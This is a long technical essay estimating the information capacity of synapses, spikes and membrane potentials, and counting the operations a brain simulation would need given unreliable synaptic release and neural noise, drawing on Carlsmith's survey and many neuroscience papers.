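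The head volumes covered a 60-fold range. Because the spread is a constant percentage, the team spaced its levels by a constant ratio, choosing the ratio so that the bell curves of neighbouring sizes overlap by 31%:

number of sizes = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor 1.015 comes from the fact that 69% of a normal distribution lies within 1.015 standard deviations of the average. Twenty-six sizes correspond to 4.7 bits. Raising the criterion from 69% to 76% reduces the number of sizes to 23, or 4.5 bits.

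Bartol and colleagues describe the 69% as how often an ideal observer would judge a size correctly. But their formula spaces neighbouring sizes about two standard deviations apart, and an observer choosing between two such neighbours would be right about 84% of the time. An accuracy of 69% corresponds to a gap of only one standard deviation, which would give 51 sizes, or 5.7 bits.

The estimate of the spread errs in the other direction. Each pair has only two spines, and the usual correction for such small samples raises the median from 0.083 to 0.12. Even then, if sizes are normally distributed, the median of standard deviations calculated from pairs is only about two thirds of the true standard deviation, so the true value would be around 0.17. With that spread, the 69% criterion gives 26 sizes again, and the wider gap in the published formula gives 14, or 3.8 bits. The figure of 4.7 bits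 is therefore reasonable, but a different criterion can easily change it by about one bit.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) misquotes the study as finding "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", which would be only 2.2 bits. The error doesn't affect the paper's figure for the brain's processing rate, which comes from other sources.

### Later analyses of spine sizes

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block of tissue using the corrected spread of 0.12. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and put the smallest in a bin with every spine head that differed from it by less than this spread. The next spine head started a new bin, and so on up to the largest. This method doesn't require choosing an overlap, and it creates no bins for sizes absent from the sample.

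The result was 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. If every bin were equally full, specifying a spine's bin would take 4.59 bits. Some bins contain many more spines than others, so the average, or entropy, is 4.1 bits. Samavat and colleagues treat 4.59 and 4.1 bits as upper and lower bounds. When they added one very large spine from an older study, their count rose from 24 to 25, but the 2015 method's count jumped to 39 because that method fills the gap below the spine with sizes nobody has observed.

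Entropy measures how varied the sizes are, and some of that variety is noise. The bins are about 18% wide, not much wider than the 12% spread, so a synapse would fall into the bin that matches its history only about half the time. In bins of this width, normally distributed noise has an entropy of about 1.5 bits. Subtracting that from the total of 4.1 bits leaves about 2.6 bits of information that a spine's size could carry about the synapse's history.

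Karbowski and Urban (2023) also found lower values in a broader survey, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*. They collected published spine measurements from several mammals, brain regions and conditions, fitted standard probability distributions to the sizes, and calculated the entropy of each distribution. They set the smallest meaningful size difference using an estimate of the random molecular fluctuations in a spine. The entropy of spine volumes and surface areas averaged 2 to 3 bits, close to the maximum for any distribution with the same average size.

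Spine length had a higher entropy, 4 to 5 bits, but this is probably a poor guide to how much information it stores. Bartol and colleagues found that neck length matched poorly within pairs of synapses with identical histories, even though head volume matched closely. A feature that varies widely between such synapses can have high entropy and store little information.

The number of distinguishable sizes may also change with learning. *Long-term potentiation* is a lasting increase in synaptic strength after intense stimulation. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* uses the same information-theoretic approach to compare stimulated and unstimulated sides of the rat hippocampus, and reports that the stimulated synapses gained capacity. Some synapses don't keep their weights for long. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can vanish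 within days, while large ones can last months or years.

### From the size of a spine to the strength of a synapse

A synapse's weight depends on how often it releases transmitter and how strongly the receiving neuron responds. Spine size is a good but indirect measure of both. Larger spine heads have a larger receiving area with more receptors, and they face axon endings with more vesicles ready for release. In the reconstructed block, both the vesicle counts and the receiving areas matched closely within pairs. Karbowski and Urban add that spine size correlates strongly with the size of the synaptic current.

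A correlation across a 60-fold range doesn't show that strength is as finely graded as size, because two synapses with equal spine heads could differ by 30% in strength and the overall correlation would still be high. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* concerns the same kind of hippocampal connection that Bartol and colleagues reconstructed. Its title attributes strength to release probability, which an image of a spine reveals only indirectly.

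Bartol and colleagues mention a more direct comparison from the neocortex, where other researchers measured release probability at several contacts between the same two neurons. The probabilities were highly correlated, but they varied ten times as much as the spine volumes that Bartol's team measured. If synaptic strength as a whole also varied ten times as much as spine volume, over the same 60-fold range, the 2015 formula would give only about four levels, or 2 bits. This is a rough indication of how much precision could be lost between anatomy and function, because the two experiments used different neurons and different measures.

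Even a perfectly graded synapse may contribute fewer bits to a memory than the logarithm of its number of levels. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that this logarithm is an upper bound, which only an observer with direct access to the synapse could reach. A brain has to retrieve the information through spikes. In a review Carlsmith cites, models of associative memory store slightly under one bit per synapse. Other sources in his survey give figures from 0.25 to 5 bits, and one notes that some synapses seem to have only two distinguishable strengths.

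These storage figures don't determine how many bits each weight needs in a simulation. A network that stores one bit of memory per synapse may still need several bits per weight, because the memory is spread over many synapses whose values jointly determine the output. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) calculates how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups carry about the patterns stored in a model network.

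### The precision of a membrane potential

The usual figure for voltages is 6 to 7 bits, from a 1999 book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Carlsmith quotes. Koch doubted that any variable in a neuron, such as the membrane potential or the calcium concentration, has an effective resolution of more than about 100 times the noise. The figure matches the simplest of the three formulas, since the base-2 logarithm of 100 is 6.6. Shannon's formula and the rounding-error formula would both give 4.9 bits for the same ratio. Koch's figure is an expert's judgement of the upper limit, and it doesn't specify how far below that limit a particular neuron lies.

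If a neuron's voltage moves within a range of 20 millivolts between rest and threshold, a ratio of 100 implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 millivolts. Thermal motion of the charges on the membrane would alone produce only about 0.02 millivolts of noise in a round cell with a radius of 10 micrometres, which would allow about 10 bits by Koch's formula. The random opening and closing of ion channels and the random release of transmitter add much more noise.

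Background spikes from the rest of the network can add more noise. If they moved the voltage by 2 millivolts, the noise would be 10% of the range and the membrane potential would have between 1.5 and 3.3 effective bits, depending on the formula. But a whole-brain simulation calculates the background spikes itself, so these fluctuations are part of its signal, and rounding them away would change what the modelled neurons do. Only the remaining noise, mainly from ion channels and neurotransmitter release, justifies using fewer bits.

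These bit estimates are for a single reading of the voltage. The voltage of a membrane with a time constant of 20 milliseconds barely changes within a millisecond, so a second reading taken that soon after the first adds little information. Multiplying 6 bits by a thousand time steps per second would therefore greatly overstate how much information the voltage carries each second.

### What one spike arrival transmits

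Because release is so unreliable, a synapse can have a precise average strength and still produce very imprecise individual events.

Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes must arrive at a synapse to average away release failures and estimate its weight to within 8.3%. With a release probability of 0.2, it takes 581 spikes, which is almost 10 minutes at one spike per second and more than an hour and a half at a tenth of that rate. With a release probability of 0.1, it takes 1,306 spikes. These are minimums, since the calculation ignores every other source of variability. The team suggests that the synapse itself does this averaging when it adjusts its size, because an enzyme in the spine accumulates the effects of calcium signals over minutes to hours.

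The same release probability limits how much information a single arrival can carry about the weight. Suppose that 20% of arrivals release transmitter, that each resulting response identifies the weight perfectly among 26 levels (4.7 bits), and that the release probability is unrelated to the weight. One arrival then carries at most 0.2 × 4.7, or 0.94 bits, on average. If successful responses also varied by 30%, Shannon's formula would reduce this to about 0.4 bits. Real synapses with larger spines tend to release transmitter more often, so a failure also carries some information about the weight, but a yes-or-no outcome can add at most one bit.

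Storing such a weight in one bit would still be wrong, because the synapse uses the same weight at every arrival and the receiving neuron's behaviour depends on the average over thousands of arrivals. Two synapses whose strengths differ by 20% are almost impossible to tell apart from a single event, yet one of them will contribute 20% more current over a day. A model that must reproduce each cell's input-output behaviour therefore needs weights precise enough to preserve the average effect, though it may let individual events vary widely.

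### Bits per spike

A spike is a yes-or-no event, but it can carry more than one bit because it can occur at many different moments. Suppose a neuron fires at random at an average rate *r*, and a receiver can locate each spike to within an interval Δ*t*. If spikes are rare on that timescale, the spike train contains about

log₂(*e* / (*r* × Δ*t*)) bits per spike

London, Schreibman and colleagues (2002) used this formula in *The information efficacy of a synapse* with 10 spikes per second and 3-millisecond intervals, which gives 65 bits per second, or 6.5 bits per spike. Doubling the timing precision adds one bit per spike, and so does halving the firing rate, because rarer spikes are more surprising.

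This is the most information such a spike train could convey, and release failures reduce the amount. As *Short Term Synaptic Depression Imposes a Frequency Dependent Filter* explains, spikes that trigger no release have no effect on the receiving cell, so no decoding method can recover them. If releases occur within the correct 3-millisecond interval and never happen spontaneously, a release probability of 0.5 lowers the information per arriving spike from 6.5 bits to 2.7, and a probability of 0.2 lowers it to 1.0.

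London and colleagues showed in a simulation that much less of this information reaches the receiving neuron's output. They sent random spikes to a model cell through 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory synapses and measured how much information the spikes at one synapse carried about the cell's own spikes. An ordinary synapse conveyed close to zero. One synapse made much stronger than the others conveyed 18.2 bits per second when its effect on the voltage peaked after 1 millisecond. When the peak came after 14.5 milliseconds, with the same total charge, it conveyed only 5.4 bits per second because the output spikes followed the input less precisely. At 10 input spikes per second, those rates are 1.8 and 0.5 bits per spike.

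Ordinary synapses convey so little because the information that independent inputs convey separately can't add up to more than the output contains. The model cell fired about 10 times per second, so its output contained at most about 65 bits per second, or an average of 0.13 bits per second for each of its 500 synapses. The average would be even lower for a human neuron with thousands of independent inputs.

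Real synapses can transmit much more when one input dominates. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* measured transmission to relay neurons in the thalamus, which pass signals from the eye to the cortex. The experimenters replayed five spike trains, recorded from retinal cells during natural scenes, five times each through the optic tract. They compared how much the relay neuron's response varied between different trains and between repeats of the same train. The output conveyed 18.3 ± 4.5 bits per second. That would be 1.8 bits per output spike if the relay neuron fired 10 times per second, or 0.9 if it fired 20 times per second.

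A neuron's timing precision also depends on the stimulus. Schneidman, Segev and Tishby note this in *Information Capacity and Robustness of Stochastic Neuron Models*, and add that a Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces the dependence when its channels flip randomly. A bits-per-spike figure measured with one stimulus may therefore be wrong for another.

For some neurons, assigning bits to single spikes may be the wrong approach. Mahajan and Nadkarni (2020), in *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off*, modelled cells that fire in bursts when a rat enters a particular place. They argue that the size or frequency of these bursts conveys the information, and that exact spike times may matter little. Their model distinguishes 20 values of this signal, so a burst of 3 to 30 spikes conveys at most about 4.3 bits beyond the fact that it occurred. In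 the model, each spike raises the chance that the next ones will trigger neurotransmitter release, and synapses with very different release probabilities transmit information at nearly the same rate.

Transmission at a single synapse can also change within hours. Moya-Díaz, James and colleagues (2022), in *Diurnal changes in the efficiency of information transmission at a sensory synapse*, counted the vesicles released by retinal cells in live zebrafish. These synapses can release several vesicles at once, so both the number released and the timing carry information. Between morning and afternoon, the information transmitted at each release site rose fourfold, and the information per vesicle rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. Dopamine, a chemical that adjusts how neurons respond, caused part of the change.

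Martins and colleagues (2012), cited in Carlsmith's survey, estimate 5.5×10^16 bits per second for the whole brain, with 4.3×10^15 spike arrivals per second. That is almost 13 bits per arrival, much more than the thalamic recordings or London's simulation suggest a spike transmits.

### Bits and the width of an operation

In a FLOP/s estimate, a signal's effective bits help determine how many bits the computer needs for each number, but they don't change how many additions it performs.

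Some older estimates in Carlsmith's survey mix up bits and operations. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 5 bits per signal and multiplied the number of signals by 5 to get operations. In 1996 Robert Freitas counted one bit per spike arrival and divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers worked with 64-bit numbers. Given the same 10^14 arrivals per second, Bostrom's method yields 5×10^14 operations per second and Freitas's yields 1.6×10^12. This 320-fold difference comes entirely from how the two methods convert signals into operations.

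The number of bits needed also depends on how a format spaces its values. If levels are spaced by a constant ratio, 14 of them cover a 60-fold range of weights with a rounding error that matches a spread of 8.3%, and 14 levels fit into 4 bits. An integer format spaces its levels evenly, so the gap between them has to be small enough for the smallest weights. Matching 8.3% of the smallest weight takes about 200 levels, or nearly 8 bits. Carlsmith's guess that 8 bits are enough for a synaptic event therefore holds for the measured range of spine sizes even in an integer format, though the running total of a neuron's membrane potential may need more.

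## Counting synaptic events when release often fails

An 8-bit weight represents a synapse's average effect, but at many synapses most arriving spikes release no transmitter. If one arrival in five causes a release, the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second produce 2×10^12 to 2×10^14 releases, so counting only the releases would reduce an estimate fivefold. A computer can skip the failed arrivals only if they have no later effects, which isn't true of every synapse.

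### The binomial model of release

Neuroscientists usually describe release with a binomial model, the same mathematics that gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A synapse has *n* release sites. When a spike arrives, each site releases a packet of transmitter with probability *p*, independently of the others, and each packet produces a response of size *q* in the receiving neuron. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, give the mean and variance of the total response:

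mean = *npq*

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)*q*²

All the sites fail together with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CV), which measures how much the response varies relative to its size:

CV = √((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

The mean is the synaptic weight. A synapse can become more reliable only through more release sites or a higher release probability, not through more effective packets, because *q* cancels out of the CV.

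| | 1 site, *p* = 0.25 | 5 sites, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25*q* | 2.5*q* |
| Variance | 0.19*q*² | 1.25*q*² |
| Chance that nothing is released | 75% | 3% |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.73 | 0.45 |

If packets at the one-site synapse had ten times the effect of those at the other, the two synapses would have the same weight. An estimate of one addition per arrival would be the same for both, although the first synapse's response varies almost four times as much. *Detecting and Estimating Signals over Noisy and Unreliable Synapses* (2000) similarly found, using measurements from the neocortex, that a single synapse could not transmit information reliably but a small number of synapses in parallel did much better.

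The failures also change how often a neuron fires. In the earlier example of a neuron with an 8.5-millivolt threshold, stimulus A activates twenty equal synapses whose average effects add up to 8.74 millivolts, so the neuron fires every time in a simulation without noise. If each synapse has one site with a release probability of 0.25, the neuron fires only when at least five of the twenty release a packet, which happens on 59% of trials. Stimulus B, which activates ten of the synapses, makes the neuron fire on 8% of trials. With five sites per synapse and a release probability of 0.5, the figures are 62% for A and practically zero for B. Leaving out the failures changes the neuron's input-output behaviour, though the simulated output still distinguishes A from B.

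As Malkin and colleagues acknowledge, real synapses violate the model's assumptions. Sites differ from one another, some release several packets at once, and responses don't always add up linearly. Packets also vary in their effect. If the standard deviation of that effect is 30% of its mean, the CV of the one-site synapse rises from 1.73 to 1.83, so failures still cause most of the noise.

### How often release fails

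A textbook that Carlsmith quotes gives average release probabilities from less than 0.1 to more than 0.9 for a single active zone, the patch of membrane where an axon ending releases its vesicles. In an interview for Carlsmith's survey, the computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter said that about 20% of spikes in the central nervous system trigger release (Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter*, 2019).

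The number of release sites matters as much as the release probability. Maass and Zador (1999) note in *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units* that connections between two regions of the hippocampus often have a single release site, whereas nerve-muscle junctions have thousands. According to the textbook Carlsmith cites, synapses where failures would do harm have many active zones.

Human cortical connections seem more reliable than those of rodents. In tissue removed during brain surgery, Hunt and colleagues (2023) found practically no failures between pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with a 25% failure rate in mice. More release sites could explain this without a difference in release probability. Molnár and colleagues (2016) studied connections from pyramidal cells to a type of inhibitory neuron and found about 6.2 release sites per active zone in humans but only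 1.6 in rats, with about three synaptic contacts per connection in both species. At a release probability of 0.25, all the sites in such a connection would fail together on less than 1% of arriving spikes in humans and about 25% in rats.

Estimates of brain computation count spikes arriving at single synapses, not at whole connections. If each release site had the same release probability in both species, a single active zone would fail to release about 17% of the time in humans and 63% in rats. A failure rate measured in rodents may therefore be much too high for the human cortex, though the counts of release sites come from only one type of connection.

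### Four ways to count

The usual method counts one operation for every spike arrival, whatever happens at the synapse.

Counting only the arrivals that release transmitter multiplies this total by 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 0.25 for the one-site synapse in the table and 0.97 for the five-site one. Counting packets instead gives *np* per arrival, or 0.25 and 2.5, so the total can exceed the number of arrivals at synapses with several sites. A computer would struggle to save operations by skipping failures, because it first has to determine which arrivals fail.

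A third method adds the expected effect, *npq*, at every arrival, which takes one addition and no random numbers. The total is therefore the same as when counting every arrival, but this method also specifies the amount to add. Adding the full packet size *q* each time would make the one-site synapse four times too strong.

The remaining option is to make a random draw for each arrival. Xorshift, a common type of random-number generator, uses three bit shifts and three exclusive-or operations to produce 64 random bits, enough for eight 8-bit draws. For the one-site synapse, the computer extracts a draw, compares it with the release probability and adds *q* if the release succeeds, which takes three or four operations per arrival. For the five-site synapse, it can compare a single draw with up to five stored thresholds to find the number of packets, then multiply that number by *q* and add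 the result, which takes at most about nine operations.

| Method | 1 site, *p* = 0.25 | 5 sites, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrival | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Successful arrivals only | 2.5×10^13 | 9.7×10^13 |
| Expected effect | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Random draw | 3 to 4×10^14 | up to 9×10^14 |

*Operations per second for 10^14 spike arrivals per second*

Most operations in a random draw are shifts and comparisons of whole numbers, which need less circuitry than FLOP. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020), Christiano, an AI researcher, expected that sampling at 8 bits of precision for 10 vesicles would take about as much energy as one FLOP. Adding the result to the membrane potential would bring this unmeasured estimate to about two FLOP per arrival.

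Christiano's reasoning starts from the normal distribution, which takes little compute to sample and approximates the binomial well when a synapse has many sites. The normal distribution approximates it poorly at the one-site synapse, where it would produce a response of the wrong sign on 28% of arrivals.

### How a failure affects the next arrival

These operation counts are based on a constant release probability. At real synapses, it changes with recent use, an effect called short-term plasticity. Calcium left over from earlier spikes can raise the probability (facilitation), and a shortage of vesicles can lower it (depression).

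Maass and Zador describe both effects at a single release site with one equation:

*p* = 1 − *e*^(−*C* × *V*)

*C* represents facilitation. It rises by a fixed amount at every arrival, whether or not the site releases a vesicle, and then decays to its resting value. *V* represents the supply of vesicles. It drops by one after a release, but never below zero, and then recovers. A failure therefore raises *C* and leaves *V* unchanged.

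Suppose *C* starts at 0.3 and *V* at 1, and each arrival raises *C* by 0.3. A second spike follows before either variable can return to its resting value. The first arrival causes a release with probability 0.26. If it does, *V* drops to zero and the second arrival can't release anything. If it doesn't, *C* is 0.6, *V* is still 1, and the second arrival has a release probability of 0.45.

A computer could track averages instead, reducing *V* by 0.26 after the first arrival whatever the outcome. It would then give the second arrival a release probability of 0.36, close to the true average of 0.33. This version needs no random numbers, but it doesn't capture how the second outcome depends on the first.

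If a program updates the full model only when a spike arrives and an exponential counts as 10 FLOP, a failure takes 42 FLOP and a release 44, not including random-number generation. Most of these operations go to three exponentials, which are used to calculate the decay of *C*, the recovery of *V*, and the release probability. Counting only releases would therefore omit computation that the program performs. At 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second, the whole brain would need about 4×10^14 to 4×10^16 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar's figure of 40 FLOP per arrival for the time course of synaptic currents would give roughly the same total.

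A better program can use far fewer FLOP. All the synapses of an axon receive the same spikes, so if they have the same time constants and the same step in *C*, the program can calculate the decay factors once per spike. Each arrival then takes 17 to 19 FLOP. When the release probability is low, it approximately equals *C* × *V*, so the program can skip the last exponential and use only 6 to 8 FLOP. For example, if *C* × *V* is 0.2, the exact probability is 0.18.

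Maass and Zador also proved that short-term plasticity lets a neuron compute things it otherwise couldn't. In their example, a neuron must detect whether any of its inputs fires at least twice within a certain period. One neuron can do this with very high reliability if its synapses rarely release on the first spike and usually release on the second. No spiking neuron with fixed synapses can do it, whatever its weights, if transmission delays don't differ too much between inputs. The proof isn't evidence that the brain uses synapses in this way.

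Carlsmith guesses that reproducing what random release contributes to task performance would take few extra FLOP, because the binomial distribution is simple, engineers find it easier to add noise than to limit it, and many neural network models work without it. De Schutter was less sure, and told Carlsmith it was an open question whether draws from a simple distribution would be enough or whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more computationally complex ways. The practice of other modellers would not reassure him much, since he thinks many common simplifications lack a solid scientific basis and amount to "the way we do things".

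Maass and Zador's model shows one way a synapse could control its randomness. With the same settings, it can favour quite different sequences of releases and failures depending on the intervals between three spikes, and 44 FLOP per arrival are enough to reproduce this. Real facilitation and depression also operate on several timescales, from a few hundred milliseconds to hours or longer. Each extra decaying variable adds about 14 FLOP, so four more would bring the total to 100 FLOP per arrival. That is Carlsmith's upper allowance, which he chose partly to leave room for complex control of release. A different mechanism could need more, and would be hard to rule out because, as De Schutter notes, experimenters can't yet observe all the synaptic inputs to a single neuron.

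### Failures as a way to save energy

If synapses fail only because reliability uses too much energy, a computer that adds numbers reliably has no need to imitate the failures. William Levy and Robert Baxter made the best-known version of this energy argument in 2002. A neuron with thousands of inputs gathers more information than its single axon can pass on. It can therefore lose many of those inputs at random with little effect on its output, and save the energy needed to process them. By matching the information gathered to the information sent, they derived an optimal failure rate:

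*f* ≈ 4^(−*H*)

*H* is the information, in bits, that the axon carries in one short interval. A neuron that fires in 5% of intervals has an *H* of 0.29, which gives an optimal failure rate of 67%, close to many measurements. The match is worse at the low average firing rates that the brain's energy supply allows. At one spike per second and 2.5-millisecond intervals, the formula gives 97%, well above the 80% that De Schutter's figure implies.

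Levy and Victoria Calvert applied this approach to an energy budget for the human cortex in 2021. They assigned about 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. They also estimated that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 successful synaptic transmissions to fire. If all neurons fired at the same rate and a quarter of the spikes arriving at synapses were transmitted, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would receive 2,500 successful transmissions between its own spikes.

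In other models, efficiency is information per vesicle. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) analyses two model synapses and concludes that this quantity can increase with the failure rate. But for the random spike train used earlier to calculate bits per spike, it falls from 6.5 bits per release at a perfectly reliable synapse to 5.2 at one with a release probability of 0.2. Failures are more likely to raise efficiency when successive spikes carry overlapping information, because missing some spikes then loses little information.

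*Noisy Synaptic Conductance* similarly concludes that synaptic noise improves total information transmission only under restricted conditions, but improves information per release under a wider range of conditions. Information per release is still an incomplete measure of efficiency, because the axon uses energy to carry a spike whether or not the synapse releases anything.

The effect of failures also depends on how neurons encode information. Zador (1998), in *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, modelled an integrate-and-fire neuron with many independent, unreliable synapses. If precise spike timing carries information, extra synapses from the same axon can compensate for failures. If only the spike count over a fairly long period matters, making the synapses more reliable reduces the information in the neuron's output.

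Experiments support the broader idea that synapses are adapted for energy efficiency rather than maximum information. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* reports that, at synapses that relay signals from the retina to the thalamus, larger currents would transmit more information, but currents of the natural size transmit the most per unit of energy. This result concerns the size of the response, so it supports the energy explanation of release failures only indirectly.

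Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, objected that the simple models behind the energy argument describe single synapses and leave out the network and its task. They therefore trained whole networks on a task and found that random release, combined with learning that adjusts it, still improved energy efficiency. Most of the energy went to a small set of important synapses. Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk (2013), in *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems*, had already simulated Levy and Baxter's neuron in several kinds of network and found that synaptic noise could as much as double transmission efficiency, especially when neurons had low firing thresholds.

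The result of any such simulation depends on how much energy it assumes reliability requires. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* trained a network with a penalty for reliable synapses and tried a wide range of formulas for the penalty because its exact form is uncertain.

Malkin and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from living synapses. They took five published datasets from the visual cortex and hippocampus that give the mean and variance of responses before and after the synapses changed strength. Their model assumes that each synapse minimises its variance for a given mean and energy budget. The energy formula that worked best has one term for pumping out calcium, which grows with the release probability, and another proportional to the number of sites:

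*E* = *β*(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/4) + (1 − *β*)*n*

*β* sets the relative importance of the two terms. The recorded synapses clustered near the minimum energy that the model allows for their mean and variance, and the change in a synapse's mean strength predicted its later variance.

This is better evidence than a simulation, but Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy, in arbitrary units, from the same means and variances rather than measuring it. The result therefore establishes only that synapses behave as if an energy budget limited their precision. In the model, precision, the inverse of the variance, grows with the fifth power of energy. A synapse could therefore double its precision with only 15% more energy, which seems a small increase if saving energy is the reason release fails so often. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* builds on the same energy boundary but describes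 only long-run averages, leaving out short-term plasticity.

In 2019 De Schutter said there was no proof of the energy explanation, and later work makes it more plausible without settling it. If the explanation is right, an estimate aimed at task performance can use the expected effect of each arriving spike, with extra operations for synapses whose release probability changes with use. But even if failures evolved to save energy, the brain may have since come to use the randomness, for example to sample possible interpretations of what it perceives. A computer might then need the random draws as well.

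## Whether neural noise does useful work

A digital model of the brain needs random draws only if the variability of real neurons contributes something that a steady average would not. Some neuroscientists regard noise as a drawback of building a brain from small components that use few resources. Others think much of the apparent noise reflects unrecorded signals or the brain's imperfect solutions to problems. Still others hold that the brain uses randomness in its computations.

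### Noise as the price of small components

A release site has only a few vesicles ready, and the molecules that trigger release are in constant thermal motion, so chance has a large effect on each release. In a 2023 article on brain-like hardware, Aimone and Misra point out that biology could presumably make synapses reliable by making them larger, and that large, reliable synapses exist in the early auditory system. Neurons are also reliable where reliability takes little extra space or energy. A neuron has thousands of synapses but usually only one place where spikes start, and that place has so many sodium channels that the random behaviour of a few hardly matters. On this view, unreliable synapses save space and energy, and a computer has no reason to imitate them.

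Noise in single neurons also seems to do little harm to perception. Stringer's *High precision coding in visual cortex* describes recordings from about 20,000 neurons at once in the mouse's primary visual cortex. Their combined activity distinguished orientations only 0.34 degrees apart, a threshold nearly 100 times finer than mice achieve in behavioural tests. Noise in those cells is therefore very unlikely to limit the mouse's performance, though later stages of its brain may add more noise.

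If noise doesn't help the brain compute, the computer can add the expected effect of each spike arriving at a synapse, which takes 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. A programmer who removed the noise from a model copied from a brain would also have to readjust its weights and thresholds, because removing noise can change how often neurons fire. In the earlier example of a neuron with twenty unreliable synapses, replacing random releases with their average raised the chance of firing from 59% to 100%. The readjustment takes work beforehand but adds no operations while the model runs.

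Aimone and Misra draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They infer that randomness has computational advantages because the brain can build reliable synapses but mostly doesn't. The space and energy saved by unreliable synapses could explain equally well why most synapses are unreliable.

### Variability that only looks random

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether the spike-generating mechanism is noisy. They blocked synaptic transmission in slices of rat cortex, injected current into single neurons and repeated each stimulus about 25 times. Under a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at almost the same moment each time, but the timing of the last spike had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuated as the sum of many synaptic inputs would, the spike pattern repeated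 from trial to trial. In the best responses of all ten cells, nearly every spike belonged to a cluster with a standard deviation below 1 millisecond.

Irregular firing in a living brain must therefore come mostly from irregular input, but an experiment with blocked synapses can't measure how much of that irregularity the synapses add.

Some of the variability disappears when experimenters track what the animal is doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons that receive whisker signals while mice moved their whiskers against an object. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief windows after a touch. Spike counts varied less than in a Poisson process, the standard model of random firing, in which the variance equals the mean. Often the variance was as low as it can be for whole-number counts.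 A neuron that averages 1.5 spikes per touch has a variance of 1.5 if it follows a Poisson process, but only 0.25 if it always fires once or twice. An experimenter who didn't know when the whisker touched the object would have mistaken many of these spikes for noise.

Movement affects neurons in much of the brain. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) used video of mice to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons, and found stronger movement signals in areas closer to the motor output. Even the primary visual cortex represents ongoing movement, according to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*. Internal states also affect neural activity. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* found that brain activity differed between left and right turns many seconds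 before the fish moved. These recordings identify causes of the variability, but they don't establish that the visual cortex, for example, needs movement signals to process visual information.

Masquelier (2013), in *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, argues that intrinsic noise from ion channels and synapses accounts for only a small part of neural variability. Such noise should be brief and mostly independent from cell to cell, but fluctuations between trials are often shared by many neurons, persist over several trials, grow with distance from the sense organs and shrink when the animal pays attention. Masquelier concedes that the argument is weaker for circuits with strong feedback, which can amplify tiny independent disturbances until the activity of the whole network changes.

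Variability can also come from a poor method of calculation. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a politician with a true approval rating of 60% who hires two polling companies. One asks 900 people each week and the other asks 100. Weighting the two results 9 to 1 gives an estimate with a week-to-week standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while a plain average gives 2.6 points. The plain average varies more because it gives too much weight to the less reliable poll, even though the averaging adds no noise of its own.

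Beck and colleagues argue that the brain can't avoid such approximations, because the time needed for exact inference usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. In one of their simulations, a detector tuned to the wrong stripe width gave responses that varied 54 times as much as the best detector's. Human choices fit the general idea. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) attributed most of people's shortfall from ideal decisions to imprecise inference, and less to the senses or the selection of a response.

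Coordinated neurons can also look random when an experimenter studies them one at a time, as *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) explains. Suppose ten neurons have identical effects and must together deliver five spikes in a certain interval. Tiny differences in their states determine which five fire, so each neuron seems to fire at random half the time, but the total is always five. If a model replaces them with ten independent coin tosses, the total still averages five but has a standard deviation of 1.6. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (Boerlin and Denève, 2011) develops a related theory in which networks of integrate-and-fire neurons represent whole probability distributions spike by spike.

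If much of the variability is hidden signal, the model needs no extra operations per spike arrival, because its ordinary additions already compute that signal. But some simplifications are no longer safe. Replacing a neuron with an average rate plus random noise would discard part of the computation, and so could rounding its voltage to the few bits that stand out from the apparent noise. For the approximations Beck and colleagues describe, a model that only has to perform tasks may use a better method, but one that copies the cells has to reproduce the errors.

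### What one extra spike does

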